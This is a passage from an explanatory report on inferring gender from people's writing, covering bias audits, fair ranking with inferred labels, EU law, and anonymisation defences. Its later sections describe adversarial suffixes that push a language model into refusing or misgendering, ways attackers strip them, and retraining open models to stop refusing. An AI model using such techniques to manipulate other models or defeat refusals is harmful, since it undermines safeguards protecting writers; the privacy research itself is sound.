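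| By writing style alone | 40 | 100 | 40 | Exactly 40 |
| By writing style, with a small preference for women | 10 | 46 | 18 | −14 to 94 |

The range shrinks to a single number in the second row because writing style predicts the decision perfectly. A clue that predicted gender perfectly would have the same effect. An auditor can also get a single number by assuming that people who write alike are treated alike whatever their gender. But if a human makes the decisions, this assumption excludes some of the discrimination the audit is meant to find.

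Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county, income or both as clues to race. Every range contained the true gap, but all were wide, and none ruled out equal treatment. The ranges were much narrower in a study of doses of the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic markers predicted both ethnicity and the right dose well. Writing is usually a much weaker clue to gender than those markers were to ethnicity. In an audit based on text, the method's main value may be to stop a company from reporting a gap of "14 points" as if it had measured it.

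### When the correction makes matters worse

A company that finds a gap may want to use the same labels to close it. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) tested this with an algorithm that LinkedIn developed and used to make its recruiter search results more representative. The algorithm reorders a ranked list so that each group's share near the top matches its share of the whole list. For example, if 40% of candidates are women, the first ten must include at least four.

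The researchers used three real rankings: 3,251 chess players by rating, 3,308 American start-up founders by the funding they had raised, and 1,115 equestrian athletes. Everyone had a stated gender, though the sites offered only two options, and paid workers judged their ethnicity from photographs. The researchers reranked each list using these labels, then again using labels from software that inferred gender and ethnicity from names or faces, and compared the results with the original lists. To measure who benefits, they assumed that readers' attention falls steadily down the list, with the first person getting 1.5% of it.

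With the stated genders and the workers' labels, the algorithm moved women up the chess list, especially white women. With inferred labels, the list was much less fair. With one combination of tools, it was less fair overall than the original list, and women received less attention than they had originally. One tool had labelled eight Asian men as women. When a tool labels strong male players as female, the algorithm counts them towards the women's share and moves fewer actual women up.

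The results for the other lists were mixed. The founders' list was already fairly balanced, but Asian women lost attention because the software had placed some of them in larger groups. On the equestrian list, reranking with inferred labels produced a result closer to the one with the better labels. But some Asian men stayed too low because the software misclassified them as white, and some white women rose sharply because it misclassified them as Asian men.

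The usual measure of ranking quality was nearly the same whether or not the correction had worked. A company that monitored only how well its search results matched recruiters' requests would not notice when the correction failed. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that developers should not give inferred labels to such algorithms unless the labels are extremely accurate.

These labels came from names and faces, but the problem could be worse with labels inferred from writing. Suppose the forum displays its ten most helpful members, and three of them are women who have spent years answering builders' questions. Like the misclassified women in Bamman and colleagues' study, they may write much like the men around them. If the classifier labels them "male", the algorithm may replace them with people labelled "female".

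A ranking algorithm could instead use probabilities, but Ghosh and colleagues point out that this makes results fair only on average over many rankings. That may be acceptable on a dating site, but a job seeker cares about the one search in which an employer might have found them. *Fair ranking*, a 2022 review of the field, called the use of uncertain labels in such algorithms an open question.

Inferred gender needs to be more accurate when it is used to correct a ranking than when it is used in an audit. An auditor who knows the error rate can sometimes adjust the totals for it, but each mistake in a correction moves a particular person up or down the ranking, and no later calculation can undo that.

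### What the law allows

The European Union's AI Act has an explicit rule on using sensitive data to test for bias. Article 10(5) originally allowed only the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as recruitment software, to use special category data for this purpose. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader rule in a new Article 4a. The omnibus is separate from the undecided proposal to amend the GDPR, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*.

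Article 4a also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and the providers and users of other AI systems and models. They may process special category data if it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias that is likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also pseudonymise the data, restrict who can see it, keep it from other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged lawmakers to keep the permission strictly necessary and clearly limited, the National Law Review reported.

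The Act uses the GDPR's list of special category data, which leaves out gender, so the forum company doesn't need Article 4a to compare women with men. The company still needs an ordinary legal basis, and legitimate interests fits an audit better than it fits advertising, because the new law calls bias detection "a substantial public interest". But the company would have to show that it needs to guess people's gender, and the *Mousse* ruling makes that hard if it could ask them instead.

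The company would probably need to rely on Article 4a to find out whether it treats transgender or gay members worse. The law therefore makes it easier to test for bias between women and men than for bias against smaller groups, whom software also misclassifies more often.

Article 4a mostly gives permission and doesn't require companies outside the high-risk categories to test for anything. Providers of high-risk systems must look for bias, but for recruitment software and similar systems that duty now starts on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

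Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) audited providers of AI recruitment tools between August 2023 and May 2024. Some tools searched for candidates by inferred gender or ethnicity to make an employer's workforce more diverse, according to the ICO's *AI in recruitment outcomes report*. Several providers used inferred characteristics to monitor their own tools for bias. They usually inferred these from names, but sometimes from parts of an application, according to a passage quoted in Cloisters' *Nine takeaways for employment lawyers from the ICO’s recent audit outcomes report*.

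Tech Monitor reported that the regulator found providers often did this without a lawful basis or the candidate's knowledge. In its announcement of the results (2024), the regulator said it had told providers to collect accurate information instead of inferring it.

### Measuring bias without labelling everyone

The building firm could add a voluntary question about gender to its application form. Applicants may worry that the answer will count against them, so the firm should store it separately and tell them that recruiters never see it. American lenders may ask for voluntary answers on similar terms, according to Chen and colleagues. An open text box would let non-binary applicants describe themselves accurately. People who skip the question may differ from those who answer it. Women who expect discrimination have more reason to leave it blank, and if they are right, the audit will understate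 the gap. Asking before the decision at least prevents applicants from refusing to answer because they are annoyed at being rejected.

Instead of asking everyone, the firm could choose 400 of the 2,000 applicants at random and try hard to get an answer from each. If 200 women and 200 men reply, it can measure the 20-point gap to within about 9 points either way, which is enough to show that men are ahead. Because the firm would have each person's answer alongside the decision about them, it wouldn't have to assume anything about a classifier's mistakes. It could still use the sample to correct a classifier's results, though it would have less need for a classifier.

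However, a sample of 400 applicants is too small to measure bias against rare groups. If 3% of applicants are non-binary, the sample will include about 12 of them. If the firm invites non-binary people 30% of the time, those 12 could easily have received anywhere from one to seven invitations.

A trusted third party could hold the answers, match them with the firm's decisions and report only totals. Applicants may be more willing to tell an independent body than an employer, and the firm never learns anyone's gender. But the third party would still have no answers from people who decline to give them. It would also have to hide results for very small groups. If it reported that none of the three non-binary applicants in one town got an invitation, anyone who knew one of them would learn the outcome. For special category data, Article 4a's ban on sharing with other parties may also rule out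 this arrangement, even though it is in some ways more private.

The firm could also estimate totals without labelling individuals, as researchers can do with journal authors. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) applies this approach, called quantification, to fairness. In the audit of the phone calls, the classifier labelled 330 of the 800 invited applicants "female", or 41.25%. If it is right 85% of the time, it would label 15% of a group "female" if the group contained no women, and 85% if it contained only women. Since 41.25% is three eighths of the way from 15% to 85%, about three eighths of the 800 invited applicants, or 300, were women, which is correct. The same calculation gives 700 women among the rejected applicants, so the firm recovers the true invitation rate for women, 30%.

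The firm can delete each guess as soon as it has counted it, but that won't satisfy people who object to the guessing itself, as Keyes does. The calculation also fails when the classifier makes different mistakes about invited and rejected applicants, as it did when the program chose people by writing style. If the classifier has only two categories, it counts every non-binary applicant as a woman or a man.

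When software makes the decisions, the firm can sometimes test it for bias without knowing any applicant's gender. It can change only the name on an application and compare the results, as OpenAI did with requests to ChatGPT. But this test won't detect bias that comes from marking down tentative writing, because the writing stays the same when the name changes.

Guessed gender is sometimes the right thing to measure, as it is with reviewers' reactions to authors' names. If a recruiter reads letters signed only with initials, guesses the writers' genders and prefers those he takes for men, his bias may hurt a man who writes tentatively and spare a woman who writes directly. Ghosh and colleagues note that Airbnb deliberately uses how people are likely to be perceived, instead of how they describe themselves, to look for discrimination by hosts. A firm checking for bias in its recruiting should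 ask several people to guess from the letters, since a classifier trained on writers' actual genders may not make the same mistakes as a recruiter.

Even if every non-binary applicant answered honestly, there may be too few of them to calculate a reliable rate. The firm would probably learn more by asking the few willing to talk how it treated them, and by comparing their applications with similar ones that succeeded.

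## What stops gender being inferred from text

Suppose kestrel wants to keep posting on the gaming forum without anyone there working out that she is a woman. She can change how she writes, or run her drafts through software that removes clues to her gender. A chatbot company can train its chatbot to refuse when another member pastes in her posts and asks for her gender. The forum can limit how much of her writing it keeps and how that writing is used.

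### What writers can do themselves

Kestrel already has a neutral username and never mentions her gender. She could also spread her posts over several accounts, so that each contains fewer of the many weak clues needed to guess gender from style. But she would have to make friends again under each name, and a model that recognises authors by their writing might link the accounts.

Writers have difficulty editing clues out of their own posts. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, most participants' rewrites failed to prevent the inference. Deleting the clue or making the statement ambiguous worked more often than rewording it, though only about 14 of the rewrites the researchers examined used ambiguity. A vaguer word can still give the information away. When a masking tool changed "my wife" to "a family member", a language model still inferred that the writer was married, because people with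 families often are.

### Why deleting names and places is not enough

The simplest tools blank out details such as names. In 2023, Staab and colleagues tested a Microsoft service that they set to replace people, places, organisations, dates, ages and sums of money with asterisks. It even masked words like "husband". GPT-4's accuracy at inferring where people lived fell from 86% to 55%, which is still high for text with the place names removed. Someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" probably drives in Melbourne, but the phrase isn't the kind of detail a masking tool is designed to find. Masking cut GPT-4's accuracy by 41 percentage points on the details that human readers had found easiest to infer, but by only 8 points on the hardest.

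That test covered location, age, occupation, birthplace and income, but not gender. Masking should do even less for gender, because a place name is often the main clue to where someone lives, while clues to gender run through the whole text. Suppose kestrel drafts this post, in which a raid is a battle that players fight as a group:

*My husband minds the kids on raid nights, and strangers still tell me to smile.*

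If a tool masks "husband", most readers will still guess that a woman wrote the rest.

Later studies ran the same Microsoft service and did measure gender. In *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), masking cut a language model's accuracy in inferring the location of real Reddit users from 59% to 10%, but its accuracy on their gender fell only from 89% to 79%. *GRASP* (Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) found that accuracy on gender fell from 88% to 82% on artificially generated comments.

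### Guess, edit and guess again

A stronger method uses a language model to simulate an attacker. The model guesses the writer's gender, gives a confidence level and lists the words it based the guess on. A second model, or the same one with different instructions, then edits only those words. It may generalise but not invent, so "my husband" can become "my partner" but not "my wife". The first model then guesses again from the edited text. The process repeats until its confidence is low, the text stops changing or a fixed number of rounds is reached.

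In the first round on kestrel's draft, the attacker might answer "female, very certain" and cite "husband". The editor changes one word:

*My partner minds the kids on raid nights, and strangers still tell me to smile.*

In the second round the attacker still answers "female", with less confidence, because people tell women to smile more often than men. The editor makes that vaguer too:

*My partner minds the kids on raid nights, and strangers still make annoying comments.*

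*AgentStealth* (2025) describes a writer who had mentioned travelling with a husband. The first edit of the text failed to hide the writer's relationship status. The second succeeded because it also removed less direct signs of a shared life.

Kestrel's post is safer, but she was complaining about how people treat women, and nobody who reads the final version would know that.

### How well rewriting hides gender

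Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh compared several tools that rewrite text on two sets of generated comments, one chosen because its clues were mostly indirect. They used GLM-5, a large Chinese model, to guess the writers' gender and to score, from 0 to 1, how much of the original meaning each rewrite kept.

| Protection | Gender guessed correctly | Same, indirect clues | Meaning kept | Same, indirect clues |
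|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Masking | 82% | 84% | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Paraphrasing | 72% | 95% | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Repeated rewriting, Qwen3 | 62% | 60% | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Repeated rewriting, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 57% | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| Repeated rewriting, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 74% | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| SEAL, most private setting | 42% | 62% | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| GRASP, most private setting | 25% | 50% | 0.42 | 0.36 |

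SEAL and GRASP are small models that can run on the writer's computer. SEAL learned by imitating edits made by GPT-4o. GRASP starts the same way, then learns by trial and error. It writes eight versions of a comment, a fixed copy of the model scores each for privacy and usefulness, and training makes the higher-scoring versions more likely.

Repeated rewriting clearly works better than masking, but the smaller differences in the table mean little. The percentages suggest that the first set had about 60 comments with a gender label and the second about 40, so the gap between Claude's 59% and Gemini's 51% is about five comments.

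GRASP's 25% is also less impressive than it looks. Random guessing between two answers is right half the time, so a lower score means either that the attacker often gave no usable answer or that its guesses were usually wrong. In the second case, anyone who noticed could reverse the guesses and usually be right.

One of the training experiments shows how a tool can seem to work when it doesn't. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh tried rewarding the model whenever the practice attacker guessed wrong. The model learned to disguise clues just well enough to fool that attacker, and the stronger GLM-5 recovered some of them. On the comments with indirect clues, GLM-5 guessed 43% of all attributes correctly after this training, compared with 38% when training had penalised every confident guess, right or wrong. This matters because someone can copy kestrel's posts today and run a better model on them in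 five years.

Rewriting a comment to hide the writer's gender can also remove much of its meaning. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* includes a comment by "a bloke in Montreal" about his teenage love of James Bond. After rewriting, he is "a person in a city" who enjoyed some famous films, and Bond's gadgets have become "different possibilities". The attacker then guessed that the writer was a woman, partly because the comment sounded emotional. The tool hid his gender, but it also led to him being misgendered and removed the details other fans could have replied to.

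If kestrel sends her drafts to a large company's model for editing, that company sees everything she wanted to hide. A small model on her own computer avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that repeated rewriting by small local models can ruin a text's usefulness. GRASP's score of 0.42 for meaning suggests that extra training hasn't solved the problem.

An average also doesn't show kestrel how well a tool will work for her. *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models* (2025) found that rewriting made some authors much harder to identify and others only slightly harder. It didn't test whether gender could be inferred, but the effect of rewriting on that could easily vary between authors too.

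### Making the attacker's model refuse

*Stop Tracking Me!* combines two defences, one of which is a more precise form of rewriting. This method measures how much weight a model gives to each word of a post just before answering, then passes the most influential words to the editor along with the attacker's reasoning. Llama 2 13B's accuracy on gender fell from 79% to 53%, close to chance.

The other defence doesn't change the post but adds a string of text to the end. A program finds the string by making thousands of random changes and keeping those that make the attacker's model more likely to begin its answer with words like "I cannot". With the string attached, Llama 2's accuracy on gender fell to zero. An attacker who gets a refusal can still guess at random and be right about half the time, so for gender this protects the writer about as well as the rewriting did. Its advantage is that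 the post keeps its meaning.

This protection is fragile, though. Finding the string requires the probabilities a model assigns to its next words, so the researchers could not build one for GPT-4o or Gemini. An attacker can also clean the text before the model reads it. The string cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy across all attributes from 57% to zero, but accuracy rose to 34% when GPT-4o first removed anything odd-looking. Cutting off the last few characters restored about half of Llama 2 7B's accuracy. The string also wouldn't affect a human reader or a word-counting classifier.

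Some models still infer gender when the text contains the string. For those models, the researchers searched for a string that produces a wrong answer, such as "male" for a woman. This deliberately misgenders the writer, which kestrel might welcome if a harasser were using the chatbot, but which other people would hate.

### Removing only what the message does not need

Shen and colleagues try to avoid damage like that done to kestrel's complaint. Their system first identifies what a text is for, such as expressing a feeling, asking for help or showing professional skill. It then lists the clues to each attribute, sets how much the text may reveal about each one given that purpose, and rewrites the text once. In kestrel's draft it might change "husband" to "partner" but keep the remark about smiling, because that remark is the point of the post.

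The rewrites kept much more of the meaning, scoring 0.96 on the real Reddit posts against 0.83 for repeated rewriting by the same model. But they hid gender poorly. The attacker still correctly guessed the gender of 73% of the Reddit users, down from 89%, and 78% of the writers in a generated dataset, down from 94%. Repeated rewriting did about as badly in this study, at 75% and 76%. The attacker's accuracy on location fell to 10%, presumably because a post can often make the same point without saying where its author lives.

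Ten people also rated 200 sets of rewrites. They gave this system the best marks for meaning and naturalness. They rated its privacy about 7.5 out of 10, the same as repeated rewriting, but this is weak evidence because people are poor at spotting what a text reveals.

The system also depends on guessing a text's purpose correctly, and Shen and colleagues left out texts whose purpose was unclear. In their main test one model, DeepSeek V3.2, did both the rewriting and the attacker's guessing, so a stronger attacker might do better. A more basic problem is that kestrel may care more about staying hidden than about making her point, and a system that protects the point of the post doesn't leave that choice to her.

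### When a chatbot refuses to guess

Model providers could train their models to decline to profile strangers, but in 2023 they mostly hadn't. Staab and colleagues found that Meta's models refused none of their profiling requests, Anthropic's refused 2.8% and Google's 10.7%. Many of Google's refusals concerned comments on subjects such as domestic violence, which may have set off a different safety filter.

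Later models have also answered most such requests. In the tests for *Stop Tracking Me!*, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro got about 70% of the attributes right on unprotected text, so they refused at most about three in ten requests. In the author-identification study, the best model named the right author for more than half of the anonymous peer reviews, so it must have answered most requests too.

It is hard to stop models from inferring gender, partly because a request to profile someone looks like an ordinary reading task. A model that translates a letter into French may need the writer's gender, and a model that discusses a novel has to draw conclusions about the narrator. Providers can't remove the ability to infer gender without making their models worse at understanding text, so they would have to train the models to recognise when a guess is intrusive.

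Providers have more control over guesses that nobody requested. *DAIQ* found that 18 models often inferred people's characteristics from neutral questions, but did so markedly less when instructed to abstain if they lacked evidence. A provider could include such an instruction in every conversation. This would help gravelpath, who only wants to know about wiring, but an unstated guess may still affect the answer.

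A purpose-built classifier has no way to refuse, and anyone with enough labelled posts can train one on an ordinary computer. People can also download an open model and retrain it until it stops refusing. Refusals therefore mainly stop casual attempts, such as when a forum member pastes kestrel's posts into a chatbot and gives up when it refuses. That could still spare her some harassment, because not every harasser will look for another tool.

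### Removing gender from a model's numbers

An organisation that holds people's writing can try to remove gender from the data its software uses. Suppose the company that runs the home-repair forum wants its article recommendations to ignore gender. A language model turns each post into a list of numbers, and a second program recommends articles based on those numbers.

The company can train a probe to predict gender from the numbers in each post's list. The probe's weights, one for each number, define a direction, with women's posts tending towards one end and men's towards the other. The company then subtracts the part of each list that lies along that direction. This removes the difference between the genders along it, whereas steering pushes a model's numbers towards one gender. The company can train a new probe on what is left and repeat the process until no probe of that kind can predict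 gender.

A different kind of classifier may still infer gender. Suppose each post is represented by only two numbers. Half the women's posts are (1, 1) and half are (−1, −1), while half the men's are (1, −1) and half are (−1, 1). Each number averages zero for both women and men, so a probe that adds up weighted numbers will learn weights of zero and fail to distinguish them. But a program that multiplies the two numbers gets 1 for every woman's post and −1 for every man's.

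Another approach trains the main model so that a second model, the opponent, can't predict gender from the main model's internal numbers. In 2018 the computer scientists Yanai Elazar and Yoav Goldberg tested this on tweets, for gender, age and race. By the end of training the opponent did little better than chance, but new classifiers trained on the same numbers still recovered some of the information, which had been disguised but not removed, like the clues in GRASP's training.

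Removing gender information can still be worthwhile if the aim is to make a recommendation program rely less on gender. It is much weaker as a privacy measure, especially if the company keeps the original posts, because anyone who can read them can try to infer gender from them again.

### Who has to do the protecting

*Stop Tracking Me!* acknowledges that responsibility for privacy often falls on users, who have to alter their text before they share it. This seems unfair to kestrel, who has done nothing wrong. She has to install a tool, wait for it, check its edits and give up some of what she wanted to say, while the men who harass her don't have to change anything. People who can't afford such a tool, or don't know they need one, get no protection.

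The rewriting tool may also fail if mainly the people at risk use it. Suppose a forum has 500 women and 500 men, and 100 of the women but only 10 of the men run their posts through the tool. If its style is recognisable, anyone who spots a rewritten post can infer with 91% confidence that a woman wrote it. The tool hides the women only if many men use it too, and men have less reason to do so.

If everyone had a language model rewrite their text, they might all start to sound alike. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* studied what happens when language models polish people's writing without trying to hide anything. The texts kept their meaning, but they typically varied 21% to 50% less in complexity. Polishing also lowered a gender classifier's score from 0.69 to 0.62. Random guessing would score 0.50, so polishing removed about a third of the classifier's advantage. The classifier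 had been trained on unpolished text, and one trained on polished text might regain some of that advantage.

The classifiers also guessed "male" more often after polishing. A woman who hides her gender this way may therefore be adopting a style that software associates with men, and it is odd to ask that of her for her own protection. Readers would also lose her distinctive voice, which is something people enjoy in writing and often recognise their friends by.

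None of this justifies denying kestrel the tool. People already adjust their style to their audience, and she may prefer a blander post to another week of abuse. But her effort should not replace limits on what others may do.

Limits on collection and use require action from the organisation rather than its members. If the home-repair forum doesn't run a gender classifier, it protects gravelpath and every other member, including those who have never heard of inference, and nobody has to write differently. It can also reduce the text available for analysis by deleting old posts or hiding members' histories from outsiders. It would have to delete or hide a lot, though, because when a model was used to infer gender from people's ChatGPT histories, its prediction often stabilised early.

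Such limits work best when the organisation is the threat, as it is for gravelpath. They do little against a member of the gaming forum who copies kestrel's posts and runs an open model at home. The forum could ban him for exposing her, but the other members would already know her gender.
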